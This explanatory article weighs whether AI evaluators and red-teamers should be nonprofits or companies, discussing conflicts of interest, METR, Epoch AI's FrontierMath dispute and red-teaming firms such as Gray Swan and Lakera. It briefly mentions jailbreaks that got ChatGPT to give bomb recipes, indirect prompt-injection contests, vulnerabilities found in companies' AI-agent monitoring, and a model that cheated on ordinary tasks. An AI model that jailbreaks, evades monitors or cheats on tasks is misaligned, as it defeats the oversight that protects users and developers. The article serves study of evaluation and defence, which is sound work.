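# Should AI evaluation and red-teaming organizations be nonprofits or companies?

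## How payment can bias an evaluator

AI evaluation and red-teaming organizations, also called third-party evaluators, test AI models that other companies build. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can get it to do. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The models that matter most to third-party evaluators come from frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable systems.

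The debate over whether evaluators should be nonprofits or companies is mostly about conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could bias an evaluator's judgement. METR is a nonprofit and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs and Lakera started as companies, and Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit to a company in 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI companies, writes that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and supplement a developer's own expertise. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside teams run their own evaluations on its models before release and review its testing methods, and subject experts try a model on tasks from their field and score its help. For GPT-5, some testers received versions with fewer safeguards,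 and some could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Summaries of the testing often appear in the system card, the document a company publishes with a model describing its abilities, tests and safeguards.

In a private security test, a client hires attackers to look for holes in its system and then fixes the ones they find. The client has good reason to want the testers to find every hole, because criminals can use any that they miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites penetration testing, the established form of this work in computer security, as evidence that testers can use adversarial methods and still cooperate with the client. An assessment meant for the public is read by customers, insurers and regulators who cannot inspect the model themselves, so the client gains from a good verdict whether or not it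 is true. A company can also make a private result public by quoting it in a system card, and the company chooses which results to quote.

### Four questions that the debate merges

An evaluator's legal form doesn't determine who pays it. A nonprofit is an organization with no owners entitled to its profit. In the US it is usually a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit can depend on fees from the companies it tests, and a for-profit company can work for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues, who want an industry of frontier AI auditors, accept both forms and set conditions on auditors' financial ties instead.

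Under the client-pays model, an organization chooses and pays its own assessor, and its power to choose matters as much as the payment. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or credits for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment contingent on results. Brundage and colleagues consider that rule important but insufficient, since an evaluator may still suspect that its next contract depends on what it reports.

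Even an evaluator that refuses a fee can test an unreleased model only while the company consents. This dependence can put pressure on the evaluator to avoid findings that would annoy the company.

A developer's control over publication is the easiest source of bias to overlook. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require testers to get its written approval before publishing work based on unreleased models. They also treat those models' outputs, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. So a charity that declines the fee may still need OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after review. Practice varies, though. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published reports on its pre-release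 assessments independently of the developers.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical evaluator has a client that pays $2 million a year and expects it to stay three years, so the relationship is worth $6 million. (The sum is not unrealistic, since Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit of a frontier system and $1 million or more for a deeper one.) The client's model has done badly in testing. A harsh report carries a 40% risk of losing the client, for an expected cost of 0.4 × $6 million = $2.4 million. A softened report has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $15 million in other business, for a lower expected cost of 0.1 × $15 million = $1.5 million.

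Softening therefore leaves the evaluator $0.9 million better off. It stops being profitable when the chance of exposure reaches 2.4 ÷ 15, or 16%. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the situation at a time.

| Situation | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a softened report | Chance of exposure at which softening stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | 16% |
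| Client chooses and pays; exposure would cost only $5 million | $2.4 million | $0.5 million | 48% |
| A third party assigns and pays | $0 | $1.5 million | Any chance above zero |
| No fee, but $6 million in donations depends on access | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | 16% |

The second row shows a smaller evaluator with less other business to lose. This risk is why auditing rules elsewhere address revenue concentration, often treating 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where one client threatens its independence. To keep a $2 million client under 15%, an evaluator would need total fees above $13 million a year. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors can easily stay under such limits, because they have so few frontier companies to sell to.

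In the third row, an outside body such as a regulator picks the evaluator and pays a fixed fee. The client can no longer take its business away, so the evaluator loses no money by reporting honestly and still takes a risk if it softens its findings. This holds only if the client cannot get the evaluator removed by other means, such as refusing it access. A fixed fee also creates a new temptation to do very little work.

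The last row shows an unpaid evaluator. Suppose donors support it because it can test models before release, and a harsh report carries the same 40% risk of ending that access. The calculation is then the same as for a paid evaluator, so being unpaid does not by itself remove the incentive to soften a report. In practice the incentive may be weaker. Donors may stand by an evaluator that a company has shut out, or even give more, and being caught softening a report may hurt a charity whose whole appeal is its independence more than it hurts a firm.

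An evaluator doesn't have to make this calculation consciously. They can soften a report by stopping the tests a week early or choosing a milder adjective, and may believe each choice was reasonable.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on whether a different arrangement changes what evaluators report comes from audits of factory pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomized experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required certain high-polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. Under the state's rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence over a false report. Yet plants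 reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
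- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers re-checked a sample of those plants too. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut false compliance reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the result was not due to honest firms signing up for the scheme. About six months after the last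 audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to payment, because all the treated plants got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that its parts depended on each other, since an auditor could pocket the higher fee without re-checks and could still win business through a reputation for leniency without random assignment. They found some separate evidence on two of the parts, though it is weaker than the randomized comparison. Accuracy pay started a year late, and reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when it began. The risk of a re-check also seems to have mattered on its own, though this evidence is more tentative. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently had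 a client re-checked reported more accurately at the plants outside the scheme.

The problem with client-hired auditors applies to AI evaluation more directly than the remedy does. Licensed auditors shaded their reports when the client hired them, even though they risked their licences, and nothing about that is specific to pollution. The remedy relied on a quantity that a second team could measure again, typically within days, and compare with a legal limit. AI evaluation has no such settled measure. Results vary with the tester's skill and effort, so a second team that finds a model more dangerous than the first team reported may simply have tried harder. OpenAI's guidance for evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), still refers to "emerging standards".

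AI evaluation also leaves little room for random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has a handful of clients, and a specialist in biological risk cannot stand in for a specialist in deceptive models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and AI evaluation seems closer to that situation.

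Access to models is the larger obstacle. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit audits. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which would weaken the link between a company's fee and an evaluator's report. But pooling money would not by itself require any company to give the fund's evaluators access to its models.

### Credit ratings and accounting

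Credit-rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will default, and the large ones charge the borrower. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's before and after 1974, when Standard & Poor's stopped charging investors and started charging the companies that issue bonds. Moody's was already charging issuers by then. Standard & Poor's had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, but its ratings rose to match after the switch. The rise appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater, such as on bonds that promised larger fees.

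*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default, and interprets their higher ratings as more informative. Some later findings are hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that Indian agencies rated companies 0.3 steps higher when those companies also bought other services from them, and that these companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower to downgrade a company when the downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, especially if the company was among their most profitable clients.

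That last detail is worrying for AI because almost every frontier client is a large one. Ratings are also easier to check than AI evaluations, since defaults eventually show which ratings were wrong. If a model causes no disaster in its first year, the evaluator who passed it may still have been wrong. Changing who pays would not fully solve the problem. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), ratings that investors pay for are likely to lean towards what investors prefer, though scrutiny can counteract this. Similarly, an evaluator that depends on donations from people worried about AI could lean towards overstating the risks.

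US accounting law took a narrower approach. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, still lets companies pay their own auditors but restricts what else those auditors may sell them. For example, a firm may not keep a company's books while auditing it, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, set out the detailed rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. The Act also created an oversight board that inspects auditors' work and can punish them.

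An AI version of the accounting rule would directly affect firms that sell a client both attacks on its model and defences against them. The rule works in accounting because the law defines an audit and specifies which companies must have one, so a regulator can distinguish auditing from consulting. AI companies buy tests under private contracts that seldom make that distinction, and a red-teamer who finds a vulnerability may be helping to fix it within days.

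## From 2022: METR works as a nonprofit and takes no payment from AI companies

METR sells nothing to the AI companies it assesses, so it largely avoids the conflict of interest that US accounting law targets. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and began working on evaluations at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, as she told Daniel Filan in the 2024 podcast episode *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Her project became ARC Evals. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC. On 4 December 2023 it took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and announced it was becoming a standalone nonprofit.

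### Early tests under non-disclosure agreements

ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and some people concluded that it was auditing the companies. METR corrected this in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published by the end of May 2024. It wrote that its work should not be considered an audit of either model, and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect whether a model was released.

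The testers' access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. They could not fine-tune GPT-4, that is, train it further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. They also did not have access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better than the one they tested.

METR took no fee for this work, but this did not get it better access or a right to publish. Barnes told Filan that METR could only ask the companies afterwards for permission to publish related research. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she still would not describe anything METR had done as "meaningful oversight".

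### METR's reasons for refusing company money

METR's published reasons concern who pays it and have little to do with its legal form. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR connects its funding to one part of its job, judging companies' arguments that their models are safe. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and built its safeguards. METR doesn't explain why this makes independence more important, but presumably it's because few readers could check METR's judgements themselves.

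METR also declines payment so that it can choose what to study. On its About page, it calls independent funding "crucial" for pursuing the most promising research. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that companies wanted METR to promise to evaluate every new model, so that they could say someone had done it. METR turned down some requests because the proposed test would have taken a lot of work or provided little assurance. It preferred to try out stronger arrangements, such as assessing models before a company used them internally, or having permission to disclose that a company had rejected its advice. A business that refused the same requests would lose revenue each time.

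METR also wants the public to trust what it publishes. METR's *Why donate?* says that relying on many independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. In the interview with Filan, Barnes compared METR to people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn, rather than to activists who write angry letters about it. Such a measurement is useful only if both the farmer and the activists believe it.

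Filan wanted an independent evaluator that could tell the public when a particular company's model had failed a test, and he worried that companies could silence it through legal agreements or by withholding their models. Barnes agreed that the world needed such an evaluator, but she said METR had very little ability to fill that role because nothing obliged companies to give it access or let it report the results.

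Barnes shares the usual worry about fees. She gave 80,000 Hours the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and also sold it consulting, which made it hard for the firm to displease Enron. But she treated METR's refusal of company money as open to change, saying METR could charge more for its services if fundraising became the main limit on its growth.

Barnes also liked the idea of a pooled fund, similar to the AI Assessment Fund proposed in Tech Policy Press. In her version, companies would have to pay into it to belong to an industry group. The Frontier Model Forum already had a smaller fund of this kind, which she put at about $10 million.

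Barnes wanted specialist organizations that were more used to serving customers than METR to take on routine evaluations, and thought METR might then check the quality of their work. She told Filan that a for-profit evaluator could be part of the system if a government made sure it wasn't getting sloppy.

### What still ties METR to the companies

METR makes "significant" use of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. It uses them for evaluations, research and its own engineering. Although METR takes no payment from AI companies, free tokens are very close to money. If a company stopped providing them for a public model, METR could buy them with donations. METR's dependence on companies for access to unreleased models is more serious, because donations can't buy that access.

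METR has become stricter about donations from employees of AI companies. In its fundraising post, it acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave these donations as an example. At the time, it accepted money from individual employees but not from senior decision-makers, and it kept such donations below half of its funding.

That limit was generous compared with auditing rules on revenue concentration, though the comparison isn't exact, because the employees could work for several companies and were giving their own money. By late 2026 METR refused all donations made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Neither its donation page nor its About page gives a date for the change. As worded there, the rule does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may also own a lot of company stock.

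A nonprofit's staff can still have ties to the companies they test, as Barnes did to OpenAI. She owned OpenAI shares after leaving the company, pledged 80% of them to charity, and told Filan that she had sold them all by the end of 2023. She had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI and to keep the agreement itself secret. Barnes said she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, partly because she had asked the person handling her departure at OpenAI. She thought it had little practical effect because confidentiality agreements already covered most of what she knew from working at OpenAI or with it.

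METR also has a reputational interest in one area where it advises companies. Barnes said her team came up with much of the idea behind responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to pause development if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, and METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. METR takes no payment for the advice, but it has some reason to want the approach it promoted to look workable. This is a mild form of the conflict an auditor faces when judging a system it helped design.

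METR competes with AI companies for staff. It says it needs people who understand the latest safety research and might otherwise work at a frontier AI company. According to Barnes, METR roughly matched the companies' cash salaries but had no stock to offer, and making up for that could mean paying some people close to ten times as much. She told 80,000 Hours that hiring was a bigger constraint than fundraising.

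Hiring had improved by 2026, when METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described new researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, and credited donors' support and strong interest from candidates. METR's growth doesn't settle whether nonprofits could handle all the testing that companies and governments want, and Apollo Research claims that they cannot. The competition for staff may also create a less obvious conflict of interest, because a researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI one day has a reason not to make enemies there.

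### Dependence on donors

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for work at METR. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. It planned to spend the new funds on projects including evaluating companies' monitoring systems and investigating AI incidents.

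METR also receives government money. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. So METR does accept payment for expert work, but not from AI companies.

METR has many donors, so it can lose one and keep operating. How well this protects METR depends on how much each donor gives, but its About page names the main supporters without listing amounts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes confidentiality rules that cover its funding and its relationships with companies, with six levels ranging from public to known only to a small internal group. Some of the information an outsider would need to judge METR's independence may therefore be private.

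In its public case for independent funding, METR discusses pressure from companies but not the opposite risk, that donors worried about AI may prefer alarming results.

Donations may also make access more valuable. METR's *Progress Report*, written for its supporters, highlights its "unprecedented access" to companies' internal models. If donors give because of that access, METR is in the same position as the unpaid evaluator in the worked example. But METR secured the Audacious money in 2024, the same year it was telling people it had no formal access arrangements with AI companies. At least some donors were evidently willing to fund its research without such arrangements.

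### The Frontier Risk Report

The clearest example of METR's dependence on access is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

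None of the companies could veto that public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for review and approval. This time METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, told them it was not asking for approval, and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies had more power earlier in the process, because each could withdraw without METR telling the public until it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company started the process and withdrew. The possibility of withdrawal could also influence an assessment in which nobody withdrew, since METR knew that a company unhappy with its private report could leave.

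The companies could also redact or anonymize confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

METR was unusually open about why it accepted these terms. It wrote that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. For example, it offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

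METR was judging how strong and relevant each claim was while also trying to stay on good terms with the company it concerned, though a careful evaluator might have left out weakly supported claims anyway. METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It also says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. These admissions make METR easier to trust in one respect, because an evaluator trying to hide its compromises would be unlikely to list them, but they don't let a reader check which claims METR dropped.

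One reader commented under METR's summary that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's record in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that these relationships are as fragile as the comment implies. In March, METR published vulnerabilities that a staff member had found during three weeks of testing Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that September.

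On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Three weeks later METR published vulnerabilities that one of its employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring.

These cases are a fairly easy test, though, because a company benefits from learning about holes in its monitoring, much as a client benefits from a private security test. A harder test would be whether a company invited METR back after METR concluded that the company should not release a finished model.

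### Epoch AI takes OpenAI's money

Unlike METR, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, took payment from an AI company for work on FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned these problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

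Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25% on the benchmark. Epoch then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

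In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor for Epoch objected that many of the people who worked on the problems had not known about the connection to OpenAI. By 21 January 2025, Fortune (2025) had covered the dispute and an apology from Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu.

Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the benchmark, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later clarified that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch had told some of them, without naming OpenAI, but had failed to tell others.

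OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several people replied that Epoch should get the promise in writing. Others thought even a written promise wouldn't address the main risk. A company that has the questions and answers can run the test on many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The final model may then do better on FrontierMath than on equally hard problems the company has never seen, even if it was never trained on the FrontierMath problems.

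The usual safeguard is a holdout set, a group of problems that the developer cannot use in this way. Besiroglu referred to a set that OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote around the same time that the set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. In its clarification, Epoch said it was finalizing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

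None of this is evidence that Epoch altered a result to please OpenAI. The damage came from a contract that kept OpenAI's sponsorship secret and gave it an advantage over its competitors. Epoch AI acknowledged in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. Epoch's nonprofit status did not prevent this, and a for-profit evaluator that insisted on disclosing its sponsors and giving companies equal access would have avoided most of the trouble.

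Epoch changed its terms and continued to work with AI companies. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to make this information public. For future benchmarks, it committed to keeping ownership and giving companies equitable access, either by publishing the problems or by letting any company use them for a fee. By April 2026, the FrontierMath description reproduced in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) disclosed OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

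Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations involving Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and work with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidize companies. When choosing partners, it also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

Epoch still gets most of its funding from grants and donations. It lists nine donors who have given $70,000 or more, and gives amounts for eight of them. Those amounts total about $50 million, of which one foundation, Coefficient Giving, provided about $48 million, or 96%. Epoch also has a financial stake in the AI industry doing well, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its reasoning is that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most.

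## 2024 to 2026: red-teaming becomes a business

While METR was turning down AI companies' money, several startups were building businesses on security testing. Customers pay them to attack an AI system and report how it broke, and some of the startups also sell software that blocks attacks once the system is in use. Their customers include frontier AI companies, as well as retailers, banks and airlines that have built a chatbot on someone else's model. All of these customers have to worry about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

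### Gray Swan AI

Gray Swan came out of Carnegie Mellon University, where co-founder Zico Kolter became head of the machine learning department in 2024. In 2023, he and the team behind Gray Swan got ChatGPT to produce bomb recipes, according to The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024). "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," Kolter said.

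Gray Swan's best-known project is the Arena, an online contest that began in September 2024 and pays people for tricking AI models into breaking their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that in the first contest even the better-protected models usually failed within about a day. The top contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. The contests have since become more technical. One that opened in October 2026 tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page or in a forum post for an AI agent to read while it works for someone else. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes.

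Gray Swan reuses the attacks in two products. Shade is an AI agent that automatically attacks a customer's system before release and as the customer changes its code. Cygnal monitors the system while people use it and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that the Arena has produced more than a million attack records, and that Gray Swan trains the models behind both products on them. So a company that sponsors a prize gets its model tested and presumably also helps Gray Swan improve the products it sells to others.

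By May 2026 Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, and 11 recent system cards cited its work. That month it announced a $40 million funding round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. None of the investors it named was a frontier AI company. The citations may be worth more to Gray Swan than the fees for the work, because they help it sell to ordinary businesses. A partner at Wing made roughly this case in the announcement, saying that corporate security teams now want the same standard as the frontier companies. Gray Swan therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic regardless of what they pay, although a reputation for missing flaws would also hurt its sales.

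How much the public learns from Gray Swan's work depends on the job. The firm runs private contests for frontier AI companies, sometimes on models without guardrails, and the contestants sign non-disclosure agreements. Results in a system card are public, but the AI company writes the card. Gray Swan publishes its own results for named models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and says it publishes all of them. Some make companies it works for look bad. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, cheated on ordinary tasks in 18.6% of runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

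### Selling both the test and the remedy

A firm that sells both evaluations and protection has a reason to exaggerate the risks it finds, as well as a reason to play them down to win repeat business. Link writes that "every AI deployment is an open attack surface until proven otherwise." This is a reasonable security principle, but it also helps sell protection such as Cygnal.

A firm could also unintentionally build its tests around attacks that its own product happens to stop. In December 2026, Gray Swan added to the tracker a prompt-injection result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan had written and run the test itself. The label at least lets readers see the firm's connection to the entry, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy for the tracker. It sensibly keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in anyone's training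 data, but this also means outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly.

Selling both testing and fixes has a practical advantage, since the people who found a flaw often know how to fix it. A private customer can also protect itself by hiring a second firm to attack the fix. Readers of a system card can't do that, so the accounting rules on what else auditors may sell are more relevant to published results than to private work.

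"We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company," Gray Swan (2024) wrote in July, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill with auditing requirements for AI developers. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher associated with the bill, owned part of Gray Swan, and Fortune (2024) reported that critics saw a conflict of interest. Hendrycks gave up his stake and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

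Gray Swan now describes its work on the tracker as "independent safety evaluations of frontier models". This is consistent with the 2024 statement, because a safety evaluation need not be a compliance audit. But it puts Gray Swan closer to providing public assurance than a firm that reports only to its clients.

### Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board

About two weeks after Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks was giving up his stake, Kolter joined OpenAI's board. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI is also a customer of Gray Swan, which Kolter co-founded and which publishes scores for models from OpenAI and its competitors.

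Both companies have disclosed the connection. When OpenAI introduced Kolter as a director, it named him as chief technical adviser at Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as co-founder and chief scientist. But disclosure doesn't settle what Kolter should do when his committee considers a Gray Swan result, or when OpenAI chooses testers to hire. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule requiring him to step aside in those cases, though it may have a private one.

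On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's newest models resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon, though the board seat could make readers doubt those scores. As a rough check, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found that those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300. These were earlier models and a different test, so the agreement is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that Gray Swan is simply flattering OpenAI.

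### What a change of owner can do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, to test how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud and to recommend ways to prevent this, according to The Information. Some of Irregular's findings become public after a client reviews them.

Lakera started in 2021 and sold mainly to large corporations. It became known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The game produced more than 80 million attack patterns, which Lakera used to improve its defences. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* describes the company's two main products, Lakera Red for testing a system before launch and Lakera Guard for protecting it afterwards.

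In September 2025 the security company Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera. The companies did not disclose the price, but Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives an estimate of $300 million. Check Point planned to base its AI security research on Lakera and combine the two companies' products. Lakera's testing thus became part of a larger range of security products, which strengthens the incentive to find problems that the same company can fix.

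Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in 2024, and the company sold automated red-teaming, guardrails and monitoring software. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Deloitte and Air Canada, according to *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026). The buyer, Beacon, is a Toronto company that buys software businesses and adds AI to them. Haize Labs had also helped family restaurants and immigration law firms use AI, which was part of its appeal to Beacon.

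Beacon announced the purchase on 17 September 2026 without giving the price. *No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500* (Dina, 2026) reports that Haize's team became Beacon's applied research group and that Tang would lead the AI system Beacon uses across its 45 software companies. This work may be useful, but people who had tested models for frontier AI companies now mainly serve one owner's businesses. Outside testing therefore lost some of its capacity without anyone having to suppress a finding.

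Beacon and Check Point don't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build frontier models, but the buyer of Promptfoo does. Promptfoo makes a tool for testing AI applications. The tool is open-source, so anyone can read and reuse its code. It sends an application the kinds of messages an attacker would, records the attacks that work, and uses them to plan better ones. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* notes that, according to Promptfoo's website, teams at Anthropic and Google have used it.

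In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers used their tool. They promised to keep it open-source and compatible with many companies' models.

The owner of such a tool can influence which attacks its staff work on first and which models it supports well. TinyFish, another technology vendor, points to the grader in its newsletter *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*. The grader is the model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Promptfoo's default grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, so an OpenAI model could be judging whether a competitor's model had failed. TinyFish also says that OpenAI had announced no governance barrier between the open-source project and its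 own commercial platform.

OpenAI seems to have kept its main promise so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a Promptfoo release from late October, still under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify the code. If OpenAI began to favour its own models, developers could continue an independent copy, though they would have to rebuild the community of contributors. Promptfoo may be gaining users, because OpenAI was closing its own evaluation product in June and told that product's customers to move to Promptfoo.

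Rules on evaluator independence don't fully cover ownership by a competitor. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard that bars companies from controlling the evaluators that assess them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor's control. His example is the AI company Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with almost as much access as an employee. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

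### Would clients choose lenient testers?

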